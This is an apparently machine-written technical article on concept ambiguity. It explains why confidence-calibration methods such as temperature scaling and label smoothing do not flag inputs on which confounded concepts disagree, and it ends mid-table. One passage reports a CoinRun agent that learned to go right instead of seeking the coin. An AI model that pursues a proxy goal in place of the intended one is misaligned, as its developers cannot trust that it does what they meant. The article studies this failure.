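# Why temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup do not signal concept ambiguity

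## What is concept ambiguity, and what would it take for a confidence score to signal it?

Concept ambiguity arises in machine learning when the training data fit two or more concepts equally well, and those concepts give different answers on some possible inputs. A common example is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, that must tell lions from huskies. Every lion in its training photographs stands in desert and every husky stands in snow. A classifier that responds only to the animal gets every training photograph right, and so does one that responds only to the background. On a photograph of a lion on snow, the animal concept gives "lion" and the background concept gives "husky", and nothing in the training data favours either answer. Thomas and Eli call this the lion and husky problem and describe the learning task as under-defined in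 their 2022 survey of alignment research, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*.

Concepts are confounded when they give the same answer on every training example, as "lion" and "desert background" do here. An input is an agreement input if the rival concepts give the same answer on it, and a conflict input if they give different answers.

| Photograph | Answer by animal | Answer by background | Kind of input | Present in training? |
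|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | lion | lion | agreement | yes |
| Husky on snow | husky | husky | agreement | yes |
| Lion on snow | lion | husky | conflict | no |
| Husky in desert | husky | lion | conflict | no |

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and a user might hope for a low one on the lion on snow. Neural networks tend to give probabilities that are too high, and engineers have several ways of correcting this. Temperature scaling is a post-hoc method, meaning that it adjusts the outputs of a finished model, which it does by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number. Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup are training-time methods. Label smoothing trains a model towards slightly less than 100% for the correct class. Focal loss changes the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) to give less weight to examples the model already classifies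 well. Mixup trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels. Any of the four can lower a model's confidence, but it is much less obvious that they lower it on inputs like the lion on snow.

### How the condition arises

Concept ambiguity is a case of a wider condition usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training pipeline that can produce many distinct predictors, for example with different network weights, that perform equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are labelled examples kept back from training, normally from the same source. If every held-out lion also stands in desert, the animal classifier and the background classifier get the same score, and a pipeline that selects only on that score returns "an arbitrarily chosen predictor from this class". The choice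 is arbitrary with respect to what the user wanted, though training does favour some predictors over others, often those that rely on simple features.

Underspecification in this sense covers more than concept ambiguity. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights may classify a blurred photograph differently without either having learned a concept that anyone could name. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) comes closer to the lion and husky case. In some of its problem settings, the labels correlate completely with an irrelevant attribute, so a classifier using only that attribute can reach zero loss. In the lion and husky case, a complete correlation would mean that there are no huskies in desert to push training away from the background concept.

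*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical imaging classifier that people thought was successfully detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, until an investigation found that it was detecting chest drains. Chest drains are a treatment for pneumothorax, so the classifier worked on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and was of little use for anyone else.

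In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated a probably apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. They fine-tuned an existing image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it separated the training pictures perfectly. They then applied it to similar pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, and ranked 30 random ones by how certain the model was that they showed a tank. The model no longer separated the pictures cleanly, and the "tank" end of the ranking held more pictures without a tank than with one. The demonstration used only a handful of images and gave no confidence figures, but it shows a model's certainty following the wrong concept when the two concepts no longer coincide.

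The same ambiguity occurs in programs that take actions. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a simple platform game in which the only reward came from a coin that always lay at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, while a crude baseline that only moved or jumped rightwards collected it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had even partly learned the intended goal. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

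In all these cases, a developer who trains one model and checks it on data from the same source sees nothing wrong. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that standard practice in general hides underspecification because it optimises a single solution, and that training several rival models can reveal it.

### Model splintering and the happy-faces benchmark

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, researchers at the company Aligned AI, treat the lion and husky problem as a small instance of what they call model splintering. Franklin and colleagues explain that most human concepts refer to bundles of correlated features, and that a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits well. Their example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. This was easy to check and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of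 the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, so a police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

They call the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Sometimes there is only one sensible extension. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car. Other concepts have several sensible extensions. The everyday idea of temperature can become a relation between energy and entropy in physics, or a different concept in the study of how warm or cold people feel. A lion on snow also allows several extensions if the developer's purpose is unknown. An observer who knows that the developer wanted an animal detector would see only one, but that knowledge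 is not in the training set.

Aligned AI built the HappyFaces image benchmark around this problem. Each image shows a face with a word printed across it. In the labelled training data, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". A second, unlabelled set also includes conflict inputs, which are smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". An algorithm must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text. The benchmark scores both classifiers on a validation set with equal numbers of all four combinations.

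An ordinary classifier that has learned to read the word would score 50% on that validation set if the intended concept were expression, because it would get every agreement picture right and every conflict picture wrong. If the intended concept were the word, the same classifier would score 100%. HappyFaces tests whether an algorithm can find both concepts and does not measure confidence, but its design is well suited to a test of confidence because the experimenter knows which pictures are conflict inputs and the labelled data contain none of them.

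An input can be called a "conflict input" only relative to a stated set of concepts. A maneless lion in desert, for example, is a conflict input for mane against background but an agreement input for animal against background. Many features can fit the same labels. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a toy dataset in which each image has one handwritten digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". A person sees two candidate concepts, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of one zero would also distinguish the classes, as would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong concludes that the unlabelled data a system later meets determine which of these features disagree, and so which rivals are worth considering. A score that dropped whenever any two usable features disagreed would be low on almost every photograph.

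### Confidence, calibration and how to measure it

A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With logits of 4 for "lion" and 1 for "husky", the model predicts "lion" with a confidence of about 95%. In a two-class problem, only the difference between the logits matters, so a single logit $z$ is enough. It equals the log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the classes, and $z = 0$ means 50%. The probabilities of the classes the developer chose always add up to 1. The model has no separate output for "the question has two readings", so doubt of any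 kind can only appear as a more even split of the probability.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The probability here is over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so a model can have good calibration on one mix of photographs and poor calibration on another.

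Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest this is partly because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, after which it can lower its loss further by becoming more confident.

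Their comparison used reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence. The analyst groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin, and a perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes account of that and reduces the diagram to one number. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, with $|B_m|$ predictions in bin $m$,

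$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where acc is the share of right predictions in the bin and conf is the average confidence there. Suppose a lion and husky classifier makes 200 predictions, and five equal bins divide the range from 0 to 1. The two lowest bins are empty, since confidence with two classes cannot fall below 50%.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
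|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.0100 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 120 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0300 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0475, or 4.75%. The model is underconfident in the lowest of these bins and overconfident in the other two, and both kinds of error add to the total.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be confidently wrong on every conflict input. Suppose a classifier has learned the background, and a user who cares about the animal gives it 990 agreement photographs and 10 conflict photographs. It assigns 99% confidence to all 1,000 predictions, but is right on the 990 and wrong on the 10. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 99%, so its ECE on this mix is zero.

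### Three reasons for low confidence

A model's confidence may reasonably be low because the labels are noisy. If ten people look at a dim, blurred photograph and seven call the animal a lion, then 70% is a sensible confidence for "lion", and more photographs of the same quality would not raise it. A model can learn this uncertainty through ordinary training because the data contain the disagreement among labels. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the usual classification loss is lowest, in expectation, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels.

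Low confidence is also reasonable on an unfamiliar input, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a giraffe. Training helps much less here. Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, found that classifiers are often highly confident in wrong predictions on such inputs. They trained a classifier to recognise gender, then tested it on people from an age group absent from its training data. It was 12 times more likely to make an error with 99% confidence on those people than on people from the familiar age group.

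A photograph of a lion on snow can be ambiguous even if it is sharp, everyone agrees on what it shows, and the model has trained on thousands of images of lions and thousands of snowfields. It is ambiguous because the training data do not show whether the label refers to the animal or the background. A single labelled photograph in which the two conflict could settle this, but more photographs of lions in desert would not help. This case overlaps somewhat with unfamiliarity, since the combination of lion and snow is new and a detector sensitive to combinations might react to it. But such a detector would presumably also react to a lion on a football pitch, where the background does not clearly suggest a competing label.

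A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A model could give a score of 60% to a blurred photograph, a giraffe or a lion on snow. The sensible response is to accept the uncertainty for the photograph, reject the giraffe, and, for the lion, ask the developer what the labels were supposed to mean.

### The test for a signal

For a confidence score to signal concept ambiguity, confidence on conflict inputs must fall relative to confidence on agreement inputs, by enough for a threshold to separate the two groups. A fall in average confidence is not enough. Suppose a model averages 99% on agreement inputs and 98% on conflict inputs. A method that changes these figures to 80% and 79% lowers confidence considerably, but a user still cannot pick out the lion on snow. A method that changes them to 97% and 60% would let a threshold separate the groups, provided the individual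 scores lie close to those averages.

A convenient measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a random agreement input receives higher confidence than a random conflict input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. If three agreement inputs score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 and two conflict inputs score 0.95 and 0.60, the agreement input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Only the order of the scores matters. Blurred agreement photographs lower the AUROC because their confidence is low for a reason unrelated to rival concepts.

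A score with a respectable AUROC may still be inadequate in practice if conflict inputs are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs with 10 conflict inputs, a threshold that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 59 photographs, about 50 of them false alarms. That may be acceptable if a radiologist takes a second look at the flagged images, but useless for a fully automatic system.

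Researchers more often study a related task, failure prediction or selective classification, which uses confidence to separate right predictions from wrong ones so that a system can reject the doubtful ones. When the model has learned the unintended concept, its answers on conflict inputs are wrong, so both tasks call for low confidence. The tasks differ when the model happens to have learned the intended concept. A classifier that responds to the animal is right about the lion on snow, so a good failure predictor should leave its confidence high. A signal of concept ambiguity should still lower it, because the training data gave no grounds for preferring that answer. Success at failure prediction is therefore relevant but inconclusive evidence that a confidence score signals concept ambiguity.

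Post-hoc methods also depend on a calibration set, held-out labelled data used to adjust a finished model's confidence. Guo and colleagues state the usual assumption that this set comes from the same distribution as the training data. If that distribution has no lions on snow, the calibration set contains no conflict inputs, and the adjustment is based only on photographs where the two concepts agree.

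## What can calibration change when two concepts always agree in the data?

If a calibration set contains no conflict inputs, a developer cannot use it to tune confidence on them, but a method might still happen to lower confidence more on those inputs than on others. The following illustrative example is small enough to check this by hand, though it is far simpler than a real image classifier.

### An example with two features

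Let each photograph be a pair of numbers, $(a, 3b)$. The animal $a$ is $+1$ for a lion and $-1$ for a husky, and the background $b$ is $+1$ for desert and $-1$ for snow. The factor of 3 makes the background three times as strong as the animal, as it might be if the background filled most of the picture. In training, $a$ always equals $b$, so there are only two distinct inputs, $(1, 3)$ for "lion" and $(-1, -3)$ for "husky". A lion on snow is $(1, -3)$.

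The model is linear, with one weight for each number:

$$z = w_1 a + w_2 \cdot 3b$$

A positive logit $z$ means "lion" and a negative one means "husky". The logit has no constant term (bias). Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose the loss on one photograph is any function $\ell(z, y)$ of the logit and the label $y$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the weights is

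$$\nabla_w \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} \, (a, 3b)$$

The first factor is a single number, and the choice of loss affects only that number. Every training input lies on the line through $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, so every gradient does too. The weights start at zero and can only move along the line, so after any number of steps

$$w = c\,(1, 3)$$

for some number $c$. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, for example, the weights are $(0.05, 0.15)$ after one step and about $(0.088, 0.263)$ after two.

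A lion in desert therefore gets a logit of $c \cdot 1 + 3c \cdot 3 = 10c$, and a lion on snow gets $c - 9c = -8c$. The model classifies the lion on snow as a husky, with a logit 0.8 times as large in magnitude as the one for a lion in desert. This ratio is the same whatever the loss, because $c$ cancels.

Wrong labels do not change this, because a flipped label changes $\partial \ell / \partial z$ but not the input. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the logistic loss is lowest when the model gives the usual label 90% probability, which requires $10c = \ln 9$, or $c \approx 0.22$. Such a model is perfectly calibrated on new photographs from the same source, but it classifies a lion on snow as a husky with 85% confidence.

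*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) gives the general fact behind the example, that every gradient lies in the space spanned by the training inputs when a linear model learns by gradient descent. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, keeps the weights on the line. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same proportion, only makes $c$ smaller.

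The starting weights matter a little more, because random ones usually have some component at right angles to the line, say $0.1 \times (3, -1)$. This component adds nothing to the logit of a lion in desert, so removing it would not lower the training loss, but it adds 0.6 to the logit of a lion on snow. Two models with different random starts can therefore differ slightly on conflict inputs while agreeing exactly on the training data. As $c$ grows, this difference becomes small compared with $8c$.

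In this example, $c$ is the scale of the model's confidence, and the ratio of the two weights reflects its choice of feature. A single confidence figure combines the two. Temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss change only $c$ here, and so does mixup, because blends of the two training inputs lie on the same line.

| $c$ | Lion in desert: confidence in "lion" | Lion on snow: confidence in "husky" |
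|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.995% | 99.97% |

A developer can choose any row of this table, but the figure on the right comes with the figure on the left.

With correct labels and the logistic loss, no finite $c$ minimizes the loss, because increasing $c$ always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a more general result for linear classifiers. When some linear rule separates the classes perfectly, the weights keep growing while their direction approaches the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. The result also covers other losses that keep falling as the logit grows. In general the direction converges very slowly, but here it is correct from the first step because all the data lie on one line.

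### Equal strengths and faint backgrounds

If the background is $k$ times as strong as the animal, the weights are $c(1, k)$, the agreement logit is $c(1 + k^2)$ and the conflict logit is $c(1 - k^2)$. The strength is squared because it affects both the weight the model learns and the input that weight multiplies. With $k = 3$, the logits are $10c$ and $-8c$, so the conflict logit is 0.8 times as large as the agreement logit, with the opposite sign.

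| Background strength $k$ | Size of conflict logit ÷ agreement logit | Conflict confidence when agreement confidence is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 98.6% |

If the animal and background features are equally strong, they cancel exactly on an image of a lion on snow. The logit is then zero and the confidence is 50%, so the uncalibrated model already signals the conflict. Calibration does not change this, because any multiple of zero is zero. An ordinary classifier can therefore be unsure between rival concepts, depending on how evenly training has weighted them. A moderate imbalance removes most of the effect.

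Even at a strength of 3, conflict inputs rank slightly lower than agreement inputs. If the four photographs $(\pm 1, \pm 3)$ were the only inputs, a threshold at a logit of $9c$ would separate the two groups perfectly, giving an AUROC of 100%. But real photographs vary, so suppose the trained model is given a photograph of a lion in desert on a hazy day, with a background of strength 2 instead of 3.

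| Photograph | Input | Logit | Answer | Confidence at $c = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | $(1, 3)$ | $10c$ | lion | 95% |
| Lion on snow | $(1, -3)$ | $-8c$ | husky | 92% |
| Lion in faint desert | $(1, 2)$ | $7c$ | lion | 89% |

The model classifies the hazy desert photograph, which has no conflict, correctly but with less confidence than it has in its answer for the lion on snow, so any threshold that flags the lion on snow also flags the hazy desert. If new photographs have backgrounds of strength 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers, the agreement logits are $7c$, $10c$ and $13c$, and the conflict logits have sizes $5c$, $8c$ and $11c$. The agreement logit is larger in size in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. The AUROC is the same for every positive $c$, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the order of their sizes.

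### When the loss or the optimiser changes the concept

The hazy photograph was new to the model, but if the training photographs also vary in strength, the argument that the loss sets only the scale no longer holds. Suppose the lions in the training data are $(1, 2)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 4)$, and the huskies are their mirror images. These inputs do not lie on one line through zero, so their gradients can point in different directions, and the loss affects how they add up.

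With the logistic loss, the weights approach the max-margin direction, which is now $(1, 2)$. A lion in desert of strength 3 gets $7c$ and a lion on snow gets $-5c$, so the model still follows the background. A squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the logit and a target of $+1$ or $-1$, leads to weights of $(1, 0)$, so the model learns the animal instead. This is because only the animal has exactly the same value in every lion photograph, which lets the model match the target every time. Label smoothing also sets a finite target for the logit, and on these data it would eventually have the same effect.

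However, it does not signal concept ambiguity. With weights of $(1, 0)$, a lion on snow and a lion in desert get identical logits, so the model is equally confident about both.

The squared loss picks out the animal here only because the animal never varies in strength, and it is not a general solution. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied the same question for clusters of points with random spread. They trained a small two-layer network with a squared loss and with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), with and without a penalty on large outputs. Under the squared loss, the penalty did not change the boundary between the classes. Under cross-entropy, it moved the boundary, and a strong penalty moved it to where the squared loss had put it. Even with that boundary, the network could still depend on the shortcut, which in this literature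 means a feature that predicts the training labels but is not what the developer wanted.

An earlier paper, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), attributes shortcut learning to the pull towards the max-margin rule. In its linear task, a factor $B$ multiplies the shortcut, much like the 3 above, and training settles on the shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Lim and colleagues do not dispute that effect, but their result with the penalty suggests that it is only part of the cause.

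The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can also change the choice of feature. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient size. In the original example, the gradient for the background weight is always three times that for the animal weight, so the division cancels the factor of 3. Ignoring a tiny constant in Adam's formula, the weights become $c(1, 1)$. A lion in desert gets $4c$ and a lion on snow gets $-2c$, so the ratio of their sizes is 0.5 instead of 0.8. When confidence on agreement inputs is 99%, it is about 91% on conflict inputs. This makes the conflict easier to detect, although a desert photograph with a background strength below 1 would still get lower confidence than the lion on snow. The loss again affects only $c$.

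In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. In one experiment, every handwritten zero in the training data had a red patch, and every one and two had a green patch. The researchers then swapped the colours in the test images, which made every one a conflict input. Two-layer networks usually answered according to the digit rather than the patch, in 66.6% of cases when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam.

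Adam's advantage in that experiment is not a general rule about optimisers. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) gave every handwritten digit an extra bright pixel whose position identified the digit, then tested networks on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwritten one. With the same training data, a network trained with SGD relied more on the handwriting, while one trained with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, relied more on the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, the network trained with Muon learned the handwriting better than the one trained with SGD.

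### Which feature deep networks learn

Depth alone changes little. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) proves that fully connected linear networks of any depth end up with the same max-margin direction as a single layer. But how a network's units are connected does matter. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), three kinds of linear network started from the same coefficients and followed different paths during training. So for real networks, unlike in the example, we can't predict from the data alone which feature the network will use.

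Researchers have tried to find what takes the place of the factor of 3. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples on which it matches the label, from its availability, how easily a network learns it. When two concepts always agree with the labels, both have a predictivity of 100%, so any preference between them must come from availability. Availability is hard to measure outside toy datasets. Various papers have identified the available features as low-frequency patterns, or as features that a linear readout can recover from an untrained network.

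Lim and colleagues measure availability with the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Training fastest fits the patterns, called eigenfunctions, that have large eigenvalues in this kernel, and a feature has high availability if it lines up with them. On two photograph datasets, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) had higher availability for the shortcut than for the true label. In a digit task with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, which is close to what the factor of 3 was meant to represent.

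Their theory covers linear networks and idealised clusters. A feature with larger values has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns it sooner, but under a squared loss it can end up with less influence on the finished model than a feature learned later.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account based on description length. They treat a network as choosing the model $p$ with the smallest total cost,

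$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's errors cost. A simple but imperfect rule wins when data are scarce, and a complex but accurate rule wins once $N$ is large enough. The researchers tested this on images in which a digit's shape, its colour and a watermark each predicted the label to some degree. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976.

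If two concepts fit every training label, $D(p)$ is zero for both and the comparison does not depend on $N$. Under the theory, the model then uses the simpler concept at any dataset size. But the theory assumes that each candidate model uses only one feature. Marty and colleagues found that real networks shifted between features gradually and could use a mixture near the switching point. The two concepts could cancel on a conflict input only if the network used such a mixture.

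LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study one nonlinear case where the inputs are long lists of $+1$s and $-1$s. The intended concept is whether two particular entries differ, which no linear rule can express, and the shortcut is a third entry that nearly always matches the label. The two concepts differ in complexity but not in size. They prove that a two-layer network trained by SGD on the logistic loss learns the shortcut exponentially fast, and that the growing shortcut then suppresses the intended concept. Accuracy approaches 100% on agreement inputs and 0% on conflict inputs, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the intended concept without the shortcut.

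The proof also shows that the logits on typical inputs are "equal and opposite", so the network is about as confident on a conflict input as on an agreement input. In the two-feature example, the ratio is close to 1, and even the small drop in confidence from $10c$ to $8c$ disappears. The theorem applies when the share of conflict inputs in training shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger share, the network could learn both concepts in separate groups of units.

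Shrinking gradients are part of the mechanism. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once a shortcut lets a classifier fit most examples confidently, the loss on them flattens and leaves little gradient for learning anything else. In their measurements on a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the gradient from examples that fitted the shortcut quickly vanished. In the two-feature example, the multiplier on each gradient under the logistic loss also shrinks, from 0.5 at the start to less than 0.007 at $c = 0.5$.

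Experiments on images with two perfect predictors give similar results, with more variation. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half of the image was enough to predict the label. A standard network learned only the digits. When the digit half became uninformative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. The researchers could shift the preference towards the photographs by changing the activation function, the simple nonlinear formula that each unit applies. But to find the right formula, they used extra images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and the ambiguous training set does not contain that information.

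In a deep network, the scale of confidence and the choice of feature are therefore still separate, but a training method can affect both. Predictions on data from the training source still cannot show which of two well-fitting functions is the right one, as *Diversify and Disambiguate* also notes.

A network may represent a concept internally even when that concept does not affect its answer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues on images that each joined a digit and a vehicle. Replacing the vehicle half did not change the networks' predictions, but an analysis of the dominant components of the weights found that such networks respond to the vehicles internally. Vasudeva and colleagues found the same on a version in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Their SGD-trained network got 0.81%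 of images right in its worst group, but 71% after they retrained just the last layer on balanced data. The earlier layers had kept a good deal of information about the vehicle, but the original output, from which any confidence score would come, made almost no use of it.

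## What does temperature scaling change?

Temperature scaling divides every logit of a finished model by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature brings the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one does the opposite. At $T = 2$, the earlier logits of 4 for "lion" and 1 for "husky" become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence in "lion" falls from 95% to 82%. All classes approach equal probability as $T$ grows without limit, and the top class approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero.

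*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling back to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used it to test forecasts of yes-or-no events. If the best temperature was above 1, he concluded that the forecasts "vary too much", which machine learning researchers would now call overconfidence. Guo and colleagues popularized the method for neural networks in 2017. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) still describes it as the dominant post-hoc calibration method in deep learning. The widely used Python library scikit-learn now includes it as an option in its calibration tool, *CalibratedClassifierCV*.

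On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network described earlier, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It also lowered the ECE of most of the other networks that Guo and colleagues tested. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the ECE fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. On a set of Reuters news articles, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%, but it was already low before scaling.

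The researchers also tried a version with a separate multiplier for each class, and the learned multipliers were nearly identical. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that one number can correct most of it. However, their test data came from the same source as their calibration data, so we can't tell from these results whether one number is also enough for conflict inputs.

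### How a developer chooses the temperature

The developer keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for the $T$ with the lowest average log loss on the calibration set:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p^{(T)}_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th calibration input and $y_i$ is its label. A model that gives "lion" 95% and "husky" 5% has a log loss of 0.05 if the label is "lion" and 3.00 if it is "husky", so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Finding the best $T$ is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

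In Mattei and Loureiro's interpretation, at the best temperature the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average log loss expected if the model's own probabilities were true. An overconfident model's actual loss is higher than this expected loss, and raising $T$ closes the gap.

Networks usually train on the same log loss but still need this correction, probably because a large network overfits and becomes more confident than its accuracy on held-out data justifies. The temperature is a single number, so it is very unlikely to overfit in the same way. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found best temperatures between 1.02 and 1.80 for six image networks, so all six were overconfident to some degree.

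### What one temperature does to every input

The entropy of a prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if the classes are equal. Writing $\beta$ for $1/T$, Mattei and Loureiro show that

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \text{Var}(z)$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits when the model's own probabilities determine how much each class counts. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher temperature never lowers the entropy, and it raises the entropy unless all the logits are equal. They also cite a stronger result that covers many other measures of spread, including the confidence itself. Raising the temperature therefore makes the model less confident about a lion in desert, a lion on snow and a giraffe alike.

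Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and the predicted class never changes. It is a special case of matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants, and which can change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only case that never does.

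The proof relies on ties. If all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place, and the rescaling preserves this tie only if $b$ adds the same constant to every class. Ties among smaller groups of classes then force $W$ to multiply every logit by the same positive number, apart from a term that shifts all the logits equally. Softmax ignores equal shifts, so only the common multiplier affects the probabilities.

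Developers generally like that temperature scaling preserves a model's predictions, because calibration then cannot reduce accuracy. But when concepts are confounded, a model that calls a lion on snow a husky will still do so after calibration. A linear method that preserves predictions has only one number to choose, the temperature, and it applies to agreement and conflict inputs alike. Methods that vary the temperature by input avoid this restriction because they are not linear.

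### Temperature scaling in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, the model gives a lion in desert a logit of $10c$ and a lion on snow a logit of $-8c$. Suppose that training on correct labels has brought $c$ to 1, and that 5% of the labels in the calibration set are wrong. Every calibration photograph is an ordinary lion in desert or husky on snow, so the model gives its prediction the same confidence $q$ each time. The average log loss is

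$$-0.95 \ln q - 0.05 \ln(1 - q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.95$. A confidence of 95% requires a logit of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, so the best temperature is $10/2.94 \approx 3.4$. The log loss falls from 0.50 to 0.20. On new photographs from this source the model is now 95% confident and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Its ECE has gone from about 5% to zero.

The same temperature reduces the logit for a lion on snow from $-8$ to about $-2.36$, which gives "husky" a confidence of 91%.

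| Photograph | Answer | Size of logit before scaling | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | lion | 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% |
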